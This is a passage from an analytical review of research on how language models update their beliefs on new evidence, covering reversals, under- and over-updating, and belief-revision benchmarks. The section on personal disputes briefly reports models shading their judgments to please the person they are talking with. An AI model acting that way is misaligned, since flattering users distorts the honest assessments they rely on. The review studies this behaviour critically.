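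Presenting a sentence as hearsay can also change what it seems to imply. Jhang presented each sentence both after "Here is something else you learned" and after "Someone said that". The second wording increased the share of reversals in all seven setups in the table above, for example from 16% to 22% for OLMo-2 and from 8% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of some updates and does not merely shrink them. This is doubtful for OLMo-2, whose average response to strengthening sentences fell from 14.4 points to 4.7. Noise reverses a small shift more easily than a large one, so shrinking alone would increase the share of reversals. The conclusion is more convincing for Claude Sonnet 5.5, because repeated measurements of the same item differed by only 1.4 points on average.

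In one item, the scene showed two college football players in a game, and the weakening sentence was that the players were all ten years old. When a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters "learned" this, its probability for the statement being judged fell from 80% to 0%. When "someone said" it, the probability rose to 100%, evidently because the model rejected the claim as absurd. A listener who distrusts a claim can rationally move in the wrong direction only if they think people are more likely to make the claim when the statement is true. Otherwise, an absurd claim is a reason to stay at 80%.

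Models seldom seem to misread the direction of new evidence when the prompt states both that evidence and the old view. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an earlier clinical recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and asked for the new recommendation. The test covered 1,709 real revisions, such as changes in who should receive a treatment or how strongly a guideline advises it. GPT-5 graded the answers and assigned each one a main error type from a list that includes "wrong revision direction".

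GPT-5 also judged whether each answer reflected the direction or meaning of the revision. An answer that reversed the revision should fail this test, so the failure rate is an upper limit on the rate of reversals. The true rate must be lower, because an answer that ignored the revision would fail too. The failure rate was 9.2% for Qwen3-4B (the study's main model), 12.6% for Llama 3.1 8B (the weakest) and 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol (the strongest). Two physicians who graded 300 of the answers found a similar failure rate of 7.7%.

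Incomplete revision was far more common than reversal. Only 58.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers included every clinically important part of the revision. The others usually left out a detail or condition, or gave the wrong strength of recommendation or the wrong group of patients. The task involves no probabilities, so these percentages are not directly comparable with Jhang's.

### A reversed average

Wali and Tayyab found that GPT-5.1's average change in belief, taken over hundreds of personas, went in the wrong direction. Noise or an occasional misreading should not reverse an average over that many personas. However, Wali and Tayyab judged the correct direction by how real people changed their minds, not by Bayes' rule.

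Wali and Tayyab wrote a persona for each of 526 registered American voters who took part in America in One Room, a 2019 event. Each persona had 13 attributes, including party, age, race and income. The voters had answered the same survey before and after reading and discussing balanced briefings on immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. GPT-5.1 answered 72 of the survey questions as each persona, with and without the briefing, giving a whole number and no reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 questions as all 526 personas, and three other models answered 20 questions as 100 of them.

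Wali and Tayyab call a model's shift a match if it has the same direction as the human shift and a similar size, and an overshoot if it has the same direction but is much larger. A reversal goes the opposite way, and rigidity means almost no change. The most striking results come from five questions, scored from 0 to 10, about "those people", which the voters understood as the opposing party:

| Statement about "those people" | Change in people | Change in GPT-5.1 | Change in Gemini 2.0 Flash |
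|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| They have good reasons, but the other side has better ones | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Average | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |

On average, people became slightly less hostile, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. The personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−1.04), Llama 3.3 70B (−1.42) and Gemini also became less hostile, but moved 5 to 7 times as far as people did. DeepSeek V3's barely changed (+0.02).

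The average is flawed because a higher score means more hostility on the first four statements but less on the fifth. Reversing the fifth score moves the average human change from −0.21 to −0.62. Gemini's becomes −1.31, about twice the human change instead of more than six times. GPT-5.1's becomes +0.53, which is still in the opposite direction to the human change. But about half of it comes from the first statement, on which people hardly changed, so there was almost no human direction to reverse.

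These results can't show whether any model broke Bayes' rule. A briefing on health care contains little evidence about whether the other side thinks clearly, and Wali and Tayyab do not calculate which way a rational reader should move. Unlike the personas, the voters also talked in moderated small groups and questioned competing experts. Meeting their opponents may have softened them more than the reading did. The test measures how well a model predicts a change in public opinion, which is a different skill from weighing evidence.

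Wali and Tayyab also compared each persona with the voter it was based on, leaving out cases in which either had not moved. The average persona moved in the opposite direction to its voter 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Individual voters moved by 2.1 points on average, and their movements in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. A model that lowered every persona's hostility slightly, in line with the voters' average, would therefore also have contradicted a large share of individual voters. The evidence for a reversal comes from the average change rather than the case-by-case comparison.

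#### Stereotypes and the backfire effect

In the control, irrelevant articles made both GPT-5.1 and Gemini less hostile by 0.75 points. Measured from that baseline, the political content made GPT-5.1 more hostile by 1.25 points and Gemini less hostile by 0.61. GPT-5.1's reversal is therefore larger than it first appears, and Gemini's overshoot is less than half as large as it first appears. Because irrelevant articles did not make GPT-5.1 more hostile, something about the political material must be responsible for its reversal.

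Wali and Tayyab think the model falls back on a stereotype of how partisans behave instead of reasoning from the briefing. They call this "self-sycophancy" because the model conforms to its own picture of the persona. To test the idea, they replaced "those people" with the name of a party and left out the independents. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile to the opposing party (+0.24) and much less hostile to their own (−1.09). Gemini's became less hostile to the opposing party (−0.34) and more hostile to their own (+0.42). The voters had rated only their opponents on these statements, so the own-party results can't be compared with human changes.

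The contrast between parties is hard to explain as noise or a general dislike of the briefing, and it supports the idea that GPT-5.1 applies a stereotype. Gemini's results fit this explanation less well. They would require a stereotype of partisans who are hard on their own side after a briefing, whereas Wali and Tayyab describe Gemini's pattern as favouring the persona's own party. The new wording itself also had a large effect. For the same Democratic and Republican personas, Gemini's change was about −1.5 with "those people" and −0.34 with the party's name. A model that has just read about immigration may not take "those people" to mean the opposing party.

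Psychologists once thought that real partisans showed the same *backfire effect* as GPT-5.1's personas, but later work mostly failed to find it. In the best-known experiment, by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010), conservatives who read that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction at the time of the 2003 invasion became more convinced that it had possessed them. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) later tested 52 issues on 10,100 participants and, as Wali and Tayyab note, found essentially no backfire. People do move the wrong way on single items, as about 27% of answers did in the experiment by Chan and colleagues, but that experiment asked about the colour of squares on a grid, a subject on which participants had no cherished beliefs.

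GPT-5.1 might have learned the idea of backfire from the many texts that describe it, and then imitated it. The reversals would reflect a stereotype about resistance rather than resistance by the model itself. This would also explain why Democratic personas (+0.37) and Republican ones (+0.41) reversed by similar amounts. The explanation fits the 200 independents less well, because they have no opposing party to resent, yet their personas reversed the most (+0.69). For them at least, the model may have misunderstood who "those people" were.

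## When do models move too little?

Psychologists documented under-updating in people before anyone tested language models for it. Edwards had students draw chips from bags of known composition, and later estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should, an update ratio between 0.2 and 0.5. Language models also under-update, but the pattern is less regular. Some start with updates of the right size and then make smaller ones, and some keep a conclusion after losing the evidence for it.

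### Why people are conservative

Psychologists have mostly debated three explanations, which predict different patterns. If people misperceive the evidence, they treat each chip as less informative than it is, and every update, including the first, falls short by about the same factor. If they misaggregate it, they judge one chip correctly but combine several badly, so the first update is about right and the shortfall grows as more chips are drawn. If they have a response bias, they hold the right belief but avoid stating extreme numbers, so their answers are accurate near 50% and too moderate near 0% or 100%.

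Misperception fits the bookbag results best, because Phillips and Edwards found that the shortfall stayed constant as chips accumulated. Response bias seems to explain only a little of the shortfall, because the update ratio was 0.24 with washers and still only 0.33 with a logarithmic scale, which makes extreme odds as easy to give as moderate ones.

A more recent idea is that people are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is, so they guess something near the typical strength. This would explain why they underreact to strong evidence but overreact to weak evidence, whereas a general tendency to underrate evidence would explain only the underreaction.

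### A hundred coin flips

Samanta and colleagues ran their version of the bookbag task on seven open models: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. Both families are fairly old, dating from 2024. In the coin test, the prompt says that a coin has an unknown bias and then reports 100 flips, one per message. The coin lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The model predicts the next flip as the evidence comes in, and an exact formula gives the reference posterior. After 75 heads and 25 tails, for example, the correct probability of heads is 74.5%.

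The predictions usually moved in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. Small models tended to stay too close to 50%. A model that reached only 60% after those 75 heads would have an update ratio of 0.38. Larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly, but they often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

The average errors suggest that under-updating was not the small models' only problem. Qwen 3B missed the correct probability by an average of 26.4 percentage points across the three coins. A model that always answered 50% would miss by about 23 points on each unfair coin and 6 on the fair one, or roughly 18 on average. Any model whose answers always lay between 50% and the correct probability would do better than that. Qwen 3B must therefore have gone too far at times, moved the wrong way, or started somewhere other than 50%.

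Llama 8B apparently started out favouring one side of the coin. Its errors averaged 24.9, 12.1 and 6.6 points on the three coins. A model that treated heads and tails alike would have about the same error on the 25% coin as on the 75% coin, but even the closest two of these errors differ by about twice their combined standard error. This apparent bias agrees with *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, which reports that models often begin with biased priors but then broadly follow Bayes' rule. Samanta and colleagues, however, think such agreement with Bayes' rule depends heavily on the circumstances.

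A small model that stays near 50% might also have a prior that most coins are nearly fair. The prompt doesn't rule out this prior, which would justify smaller updates. The coin test therefore shows that small models update less than a reasoner with no prior expectations about the coin, but it can't show that they update incorrectly on the flips.

In a second test, the models read 50 film ratings and had to work out which of four types of viewer had given them. The models put less probability on the true type than the reference did, though the reference also had more information. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average distance from the reference was 61.4 for Llama 3B and 45.4 for Llama 70B. But when the models had to use their beliefs about the viewer to predict the viewer's rating of another film, the larger model was further from the reference, at 53.0 compared with 28.1 for Llama 3B.

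### Updates that shrink as evidence accumulates

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* describes a model that starts well. In one of its games, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B. The prompt describes two possible types of opponent and the habits of each. If, for example, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%, each A the opponent plays adds 3.5 decibans of evidence for the second type, whether in round 1 or round 15.

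The researchers measure the model's belief about the opponent in two ways. To measure the internal belief, they train a linear classifier, or *probe*, to predict the opponent's true type from the network's activations just before the model chooses an action. To measure the verbal belief, they ask the model which type it is facing and use the token probabilities of the possible answers.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the slope of observed on expected internal updates was about 1 in the early rounds and fell below 1 later. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which is the correlation between observed and expected updates, fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 across the models tested. In a form of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor, both more complex, it fell that far in only three turns.

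The falling slope is good evidence of under-updating. The expected updates come directly from the probabilities in the prompt, so they contain no noise that could flatten the line. The evidence from the two complex games is weaker, because the researchers had to estimate the likelihoods from a model's own choices of action or word. Ilanyan and Jain found that Llama 3.1 70B's beliefs in two-player poker stayed too close to what the cards alone implied, but they also report that the model severely neglected base rates. Its beliefs would then have been wrong even if it had weighted the bets correctly.

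The internal updates were much more coherent than the verbal ones at first, so a study that relied on stated beliefs would have missed most of the good updating. The internal updates then deteriorated more than the verbal ones. Some of this decline may come from the probe, which learns to give cautious probabilities when the activations are hard to read.

The stated beliefs of newer models show the same decline, so the probe can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released between August 2025 and March 2026, all made smaller and less coherent updates as the game went on. The decline was slower in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in a scratchpad before answering.

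This is the pattern that misaggregation predicts, and the bookbag students did not show it. Averaging the evidence instead of adding it up can produce this pattern, because the tenth observation changes an average by only about a tenth as much as the first. Averaging is roughly right for estimating a coin's bias, where each new flip should matter less than the one before, but wrong for deciding between two known types of opponent, where every action should count equally. The study doesn't test this explanation, but a model that judged the opponent's type from how often it played A could easily make this mistake.

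Uneven memory may also contribute. In round 15, the probes could recover the opponent's first and most recent actions from Llama's activations much more easily than the actions in between. If the actions that are harder to recover also affect the belief less, each new action reduces the influence of the one before it. The measured update would then be the effect of the new action minus part of the effect of the previous one.

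### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

A model may also need to revise its belief when evidence is withdrawn. Suppose a newspaper's story about a lost supplier has raised the model's credence that a bridge will open late from 20% to 43%, and the newspaper then withdraws the story. If the withdrawal reveals nothing more about the bridge, the credence should return to 20%. A model that stays at 43% has made no update, and one that drops only to 30% has an update ratio of about 0.5. But if the contractor's accounts independently show that the supplier is gone, the credence should barely move, and returning to 20% is an over-update.

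*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests for both errors. It is named after AGM theory, a logic of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The theory covers accepting and giving up statements, without using probabilities. Among other things, it requires a reasoner to accept the new information, stay consistent and give up no more beliefs than necessary. The benchmark tests whether seven models meet these requirements in 2,400 artificial scenarios.

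The models usually accepted new information and avoided contradictions, but they changed more beliefs than necessary. When they had to revise repeatedly, they both kept using information that the scenario had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The benchmark's term for the first error is belief inertia. It is the clearest sign here of under-updating, but like the yes-or-no answers in DERELAB, it doesn't show how confident a model remained.

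Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found that models more often drop an answer too easily than keep it too long. In their simplest task, the rule is to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B also has priority. B is the right choice, and it remains right if the user withdraws its priority, because it has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change when the priority is withdrawn.

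Ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters answered before and after such withdrawals. The other three tasks involved keeping track of a changing situation (bAbI) and drawing logical conclusions from statements in ordinary language (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table shows the average share of correct answers. The figures in brackets are for models that first wrote a brief reason:

| Task | Before the withdrawal | After, when the answer should stay the same | After, when the answer should change |
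|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% (74.5%) | 93.1% (91.8%) |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% (79.8%) | 56.4% (80.1%) |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% (53.5%) | 81.3% (80.9%) |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% (41.2%) | 42.3% (58.4%) |

In the candidate task, the models almost always changed their answer when they should have, but they also abandoned the correct candidate more than half the time when they should have kept it. They seem to have treated the loss of one reason for a conclusion as grounds for abandoning it. The low scores in the last column for bAbI and ProofWriter may reflect a failure to revise, but they may also come from ordinary mistakes in reasoning. The models were often wrong on these tasks even before the withdrawal, and a wrong answer afterward isn't necessarily the old answer.

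In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) found a similar tension when they tested about 30 models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, on an earlier benchmark, Belief-R. In one item, the model reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads a third premise, either that she will study late if the library stays open or that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. The library premise should cast doubt on the conclusion, because she can't study in a closed library. The textbook premise only gives another reason for studying late, so the conclusion should stand.

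Models that were good at revising their conclusion when a new premise undermined it were often bad at keeping it when nothing had undermined it. A model that changed its answers too readily would show this trade-off even if it didn't understand the new premise. For example, a model that always answered "she may or may not study late" would get every item right where the conclusion should be revised and every item wrong where it should be kept.

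Some of the apparent under-updating may also be correct reasoning from a literal reading of the premises. The task is to say what necessarily follows if all the premises are true, and taken literally they still imply that she will study late. The benchmark's answer depends on reading "if the library stays open" as "only if the library stays open", as most people do.

### Do these results share a cause?

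Three explanations could account for these results: models lose track of evidence in long prompts, they stick to their earlier answers, or they are weak at inference. Each explanation predicts under-updating in different situations.

Models under-update even when prompts are short, which is evidence against long prompts being the cause. In the strategic games, updates shrink even though each round adds only about one line of text. Imran and colleagues found slopes below 1 for updates on single pieces of evidence, where there was no long history to lose track of.

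BayesBench also offers a more direct test. Samanta and colleagues gave Qwen 3B the same 100 coin flips with different numbers of flips in each message:

| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (percentage points) | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

As the number of flips in each message increases, the error falls at first and then rises again. The way the prompt divides up the evidence clearly matters, but length alone doesn't explain the pattern. Putting more flips in each message shortens the conversation, because it removes the repeated wording and the replies in between, so the error should fall steadily if only length mattered.

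Attachment to earlier answers can't fully explain under-updating, because it also occurs when the model can't see what it said before. In the coin test, small models stayed too close to 50% even though their earlier predictions did not appear in the conversation, where the only replies were a fixed "Noted." after each message. In the repeated two-action game, the researchers also asked about the opponent in a fresh prompt, which listed the model's past actions but not its past beliefs.

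Park and colleagues tried hiding the earlier answer by preventing the last token of the prompt from attending to it. If attachment to that answer had stopped the models from revising, this should have raised their accuracy when the answer needed to change. Instead, accuracy fell by 1 to 1.4 percentage points on three tasks and by 16.4 on bAbI. The test is imperfect because information about the earlier answer can still reach the last token through the tokens in between.

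The best evidence for attachment comes from the part of BayesBench about personal disputes. In one version, the models received the facts with only neutral acknowledgements in between. In another, they talked with a simulated poster who revealed the same facts, and their own replies stayed in the conversation. The models gave a lower probability that the poster was in the wrong when they talked with the poster. Larger models reduced this bias as more evidence arrived, while smaller ones tended to keep it. The models' earlier reassurances may have kept the probability low, but so may a general tendency to please the person they were talking to. The rigid survey personas of DeepSeek V3 and the many unchanged forecasts in EvolveCast don't show which explanation is right, because neither study varied whether the model could see its earlier answer.

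Weak inference explains more of the results. If it causes under-updating, larger models and models that reason before they answer should under-update less. Larger models were better at telling the coins apart and recognising types of viewer, and the two models that reasoned in a scratchpad lost coherence more slowly in the games. Writing a brief reason also raised accuracy on bAbI from 56.4% to 80.1% in cases where the answer had to change. Without such reasoning, Gemma 3's score on those cases rose from 27.6% with 4 billion parameters to 97.0% with 12 billion, but Qwen3's rose only from 51.4% with 4 billion to 56.2% with 14 billion.

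The weakness can appear even in a task as simple as the coin test. Every request for a prediction includes the running totals of heads and tails, so the model only has to turn "75 heads, 25 tails" into a probability near 75%. Qwen 3B's error changed with the number of flips per message, even though the totals were the same.

But better inference does not reliably produce updates of the right size. In the coin test, the larger models often over-updated instead of under-updating. *AGM-Bench* found that the reasoning-trained models it tested, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but deteriorated faster over repeated ones. This may be because a model that reasons at length draws many conclusions from a fact, and must find and withdraw all of them if the fact turns out to be false.

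## When do models move too far?

In the coin test of BayesBench, the larger models often moved too far towards 0% or 100%, and some survey personas changed several times as much as the voters they imitated. Models also over-update on evidence that is much harder to weigh than coin flips, such as laboratory results, an opponent's bets in poker and advice from another model. The estimated updates range from slightly too large to about eight times too large. In one model, the size of an update was so weakly related to the strength of the evidence that no single multiplier describes the error.

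### Sixteen experimental results

Igoe and colleagues built the EDB-Bio benchmark from 96,000 hypotheses in three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need for growth, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each hypothesis has a real measurement that tests it directly. The model doesn't see that measurement, but gives a probability for the hypothesis as it receives up to 16 related results.

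One hypothesis is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a stomach cancer cell line. Two of the six results concern the same drug and gene in other cells. The gene's activity fell in a lung cancer line and rose by about as much in a skin cancer line. The other four results involve different drugs and are barely relevant. The hidden measurement supported the hypothesis, but the six results were weak evidence, and most of the evidence is about as weak. In the drug experiments, 88% of the results show no clear effect, so the correct update is usually small.

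Igoe and colleagues judge updates by outcomes, and a slope below 1 means that the updates are too large. Suppose a model moves from 50% to 80% after seeing a result, a shift of 6 decibans. With a slope of 0.13, it should have moved only 0.8 decibans, to about 54%. With a slope of 0.89, it should have moved to 77%.

The table compares the open model Qwen3 (30 billion parameters), two commercial models from mid-2026, and three versions of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained on the task and named Ibis0. The ranking score is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true hypothesis than to a false one.

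| Model | Squared error | Ranking score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.74 | between 0.13 and 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.75 | between 0.13 and 0.89 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.50 | none |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.73 | between 0.41 and 0.89 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

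Every slope is below 1, and only for the version of Ibis0 without reasoning does the margin of error include 1.

On average, each model still raised its credence after supporting results, lowered it after contrary ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones. By the sixteenth result, Qwen3 without reasoning had moved 4.4 decibans towards the truth, the most of any model, compared with 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. Qwen3 still had the worst squared error because its individual steps were far larger than the evidence warranted.

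Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher squared error than someone who always answers 50%, although they could tell true hypotheses from false ones fairly well. Their probabilities were generally too low. The cause may be their priors more than their updates. In the data behind the hypotheses about gene dependence, only about one gene–cell pair in ten is a dependency, but Igoe and colleagues chose the test items so that half the hypotheses are true, so a prior that would be sensible in a laboratory could be too low for this test. A low prior should not distort the slope, because changing the share of true hypotheses multiplies all the odds by the same factor, and the slope depends only on their ratios.

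Random variation in the answers is a more serious problem, because it lowers the slope. Igoe and colleagues drew only one answer per question from each model that writes its probability as text, so some of Qwen3's eightfold excess must come from this variation. The Ibis0 classifier does not have this problem, because it computes its probability directly and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Its slope of 0.41 is therefore the study's best evidence that a model over-updated.

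### The most accurate forecaster still over-updated

The classifier's updates were about 2.4 times too large, but it still forecast best, partly because some of its accuracy came from its priors. On genetic variants, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before seeing any evidence, and all 16 results added only five percentage points. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a model that learned about one variant in training already has a good deal of information about its neighbours. On gene dependence, the classifier started near 50% and gained 18 points from the evidence.

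The classifier also combined evidence inconsistently. If two results are independent, their joint effect in decibans should equal the sum of their separate effects. Igoe and colleagues tested this with matched pairs of supporting and contrary results. The classifier missed the sum by 4.2 decibans and Qwen3 without reasoning missed it by 7.5. The two versions of Ibis0 that write their answers missed it by less than 1. The classifier also gave about one deciban of extra weight to results that came early.

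All three versions learned from a *proper scoring rule*, which scores forecasts so that a forecaster does best, on average, by stating its true credence. For the two that write their answers, the reward was 1 minus the squared error. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, the expected squared error is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so false certainty lowers the reward on average. The classifier trained on log loss, which is also a proper scoring rule.

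Neither rule scores an update directly. Each training example showed the model one set of results and asked for one probability, so the training never compared a prior with a posterior. Training still raised the slope from 0.13 to 0.89 in the version without reasoning. This model also became more selective. It tended to make larger updates on evidence that biologists consider more relevant, but the rank correlations were only 0.18 to 0.37 in the three areas. The classifier's correlations were about half as large.

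The slopes of 0.89 and 0.41 are not fully comparable, because they leave out every case in which a model repeated its previous answer. These cases make up 68% of the updates for Ibis0 without reasoning and 1% for the classifier, so 0.89 describes only about a third of Ibis0's updates. Repeating the previous answer was often right, since most results were uninformative, but a model that ignored weak evidence and reacted correctly to strong evidence would get the same slope.

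The training carried over only partly to new subjects. When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration (how well the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies). It kept essentially none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration result may also overstate how much carried over, because half the hypotheses in each area were true, and a model could do better in the third area just by learning to give answers around 50%.

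Over-updating can also make experiments seem more informative than they are. Igoe and colleagues used the classifier to choose which hidden result to reveal next, by calculating how much each would reduce the classifier's uncertainty. The first result chosen this way reduced the uncertainty by 0.155 bits, about 2.5 times as much as the best choice by a commercial model. But the same classifier also measured how much uncertainty each choice removed. If it moves from 50% to 80% when only 64% is justified, it records a gain of 0.28 bits instead of 0.06. When measured by credence in the truth, the method only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5.

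### Why "too large" can be an incomplete diagnosis

Dividing every update by a constant corrects a model that consistently gives evidence too much weight. It does not help much if the updates are unrelated to the evidence, as they nearly were in Ilanyan and Jain's poker study. Llama 3.1 70B shifted its beliefs 3 to 6 times too far in response to its opponent's bets. The shifts were all nearly the same size, and their correlation with the shifts that Bayes' rule required was only about 0.06.

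Suppose a model always moves 12 decibans, whether the evidence is worth 2 or 6. Its average update is three times too large. Dividing each update by three gives 4 decibans in both cases, so the model still over-updates on the weaker evidence, moving twice as far as it should, and now under-updates on the stronger evidence, moving only two thirds as far as it should.

The direction of Llama's updates was probably unreliable too. If the required shifts follow a bell curve around zero and every update has the same size, a model that always moves the right way would have a correlation of about 0.8 between its updates and the required shifts. A correlation of 0.06 would mean that it moves the right way only about 54% of the time. Multiplying the updates by a positive number would not correct the rest, because it changes their size but not their direction.

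The two slopes from the earlier comparison of statistics lead to contradictory labels here. If "3 to 6 times too large" describes the typical size of the updates, the slope of observed on expected updates is the correlation times that factor, or 0.18 to 0.36, which counts as under-updating. The slope of expected on observed updates is the correlation divided by the factor, or 0.01 to 0.02. The updates would therefore best match the expected ones if they were shrunk to 1 to 2% of their size, which counts as at least fiftyfold over-updating. Both calculations are correct, and both slopes are low because the updates hardly follow the evidence. The second is even lower because the updates are also too large.

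Llama's updates were large but went in nearly random directions, which also explains why it still ended up slightly closer to the posterior based on the cards alone than to the one that used the bets. It changed its estimates a great deal without using the information in the bets. Ilanyan and Jain describe this result as belief inertia, although "inertia" suggests that the estimates stayed where they were.

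Llama also neglected base rates, which is a separate error. It gave weak, "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%, a difference of almost 10 decibans.

### Over-reaction in a series of experiments

Akke and colleagues studied models that choose their own evidence. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for the best combination of ingredients or components in seven sets of published chemical and biological data. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of combinations and saw how well they had worked. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the first model's credence that each ingredient or component belonged to the best combination.

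All five models over-reacted to new results by both the martingale score and excess movement, but reversed updates could have produced the same signs. The estimates of the models' credences also depend on the second model's reading, though they agreed fairly well with the models' choices (a correlation of 0.76).

Akke and colleagues ran each task with the real names, with generic labels such as "ligand 1", and with the chemical options replaced by unrelated things such as makes of car and kinds of bird. The models over-reacted in every version, so the over-reaction did not depend on knowledge of chemistry. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of data as after later batches. The first data should usually change a belief the most, but the models over-reacted at that step too.

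These results appear to conflict with those of He and colleagues, who found that models became more entrenched in their initial views as they reasoned. The results may differ because the models in that study received no new data between steps. A model that has only its own reasoning may move further toward the view it already favours, while one that receives new results may let them replace much of its earlier belief. Neither study tested this explanation by adding or removing data within the same task.

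### Advice from another model

The most controlled measurements of over-updating come from an experiment where the only evidence is one piece of advice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave the answer of another language model, which was either the same or the opposite, along with that model's accuracy, a figure between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could pair any advice with any accuracy. The second prompt showed the model's own first answer in half the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

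The stated accuracy determines the correct update. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, its advice has a likelihood ratio of 4. Kumaran and colleagues took the model's initial credence from its token probabilities, after a correction for overconfidence, and calculated the posterior from there. The following ratios come from trials with the first answer hidden:

| Model | Opposing advice | Supporting advice |
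|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 |

The models thus seem to have treated supporting advice almost correctly and given opposing advice two to three times its proper weight. However, these ratios are calculated in percentage points rather than log odds, and that choice could produce much of the difference. Suppose a model is 95% confident in its answer and hears from an adviser that is right 90% of the time. Supporting advice should raise its confidence to 99.4%, and opposing advice should lower it to 68%. A model that doubles the weight of all advice in log odds would instead move to 99.9% and 19%. In percentage points, its update would be 1.12 times the correct size after supporting advice and 2.80 times after opposing advice, even though it treats both kinds of advice the same way.

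The over-updating on opposing advice is therefore well established, but the correct handling of supporting advice is not.

Agreement may also deserve less weight than Kumaran and colleagues' ideal observer gives it. The prompt says that the adviser learned from exactly the same data as the model, so the two may make the same mistakes. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, agreement should raise the model's credence to 84%. If they are both right 60% of the time and both wrong 20% of the time, each is still right 70% of the time, but agreement should raise the model's credence to only 75%. Disagreement should lower it to 50% in either case. A model that accounted for the shared training should therefore have moved less than the ideal observer after supporting advice, but all three models moved slightly more.

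### Weak and strong evidence

The same model can over-update in one situation and under-update in another, and the strength of the evidence may be one reason. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, the economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found that people update too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. Updates of nearly constant size, like Llama's in poker, would produce the same pattern. A model that always moves 6 decibans over-updates on evidence weaker than that and under-updates on anything stronger.

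Kumaran and colleagues' results allow a test of this in log odds. With the first answer hidden, they found the initial credence at which Gemma 3 12B gave up its answer half the time after opposing advice. At that point the advice has just cancelled the model's initial credence, so the initial credence in decibans shows how much evidence the model treated the advice as being worth:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Correct weight of the advice (decibans) | Initial credence at which half of the answers changed | Weight the model gave it (decibans) |
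|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 77% | 5.2 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 92% | 10.6 |
| 70% | 3.7 | 96% | 13.8 |

When a question has two possible answers, advice from an adviser who is right half the time provides no information, yet the model gave it a weight of about 5 decibans. The disagreement itself apparently caused this spurious update. The model did respond to the adviser's stated accuracy, but the total weight it gave the advice was six times too large at 60% accuracy and 3.8 times too large at 70%.

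The falling ratio resembles the first half of the human pattern, but the second half is missing because the ratio stays well above 1. People in the laboratory react about correctly to a signal that is right 60% of the time, whereas Gemma gave evidence of that strength six times its proper weight. Akke and colleagues note that models have also over-reacted to weak signals in abstract card-drawing tasks. The results from EDB-Bio fit this pattern too, since most of its evidence is weak.

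The strength of the evidence can't be the only factor in how far a model moves. Phillips and Edwards found that people under-updated when each chip drawn from a bookbag gave a few decibans of evidence, about as much as advice that is right 70% of the time. Imran and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text also under-updated on single pieces of evidence, with slopes below 1. No one ever contradicted those models, and that may matter as much as the strength of the evidence.

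### Repeated evidence

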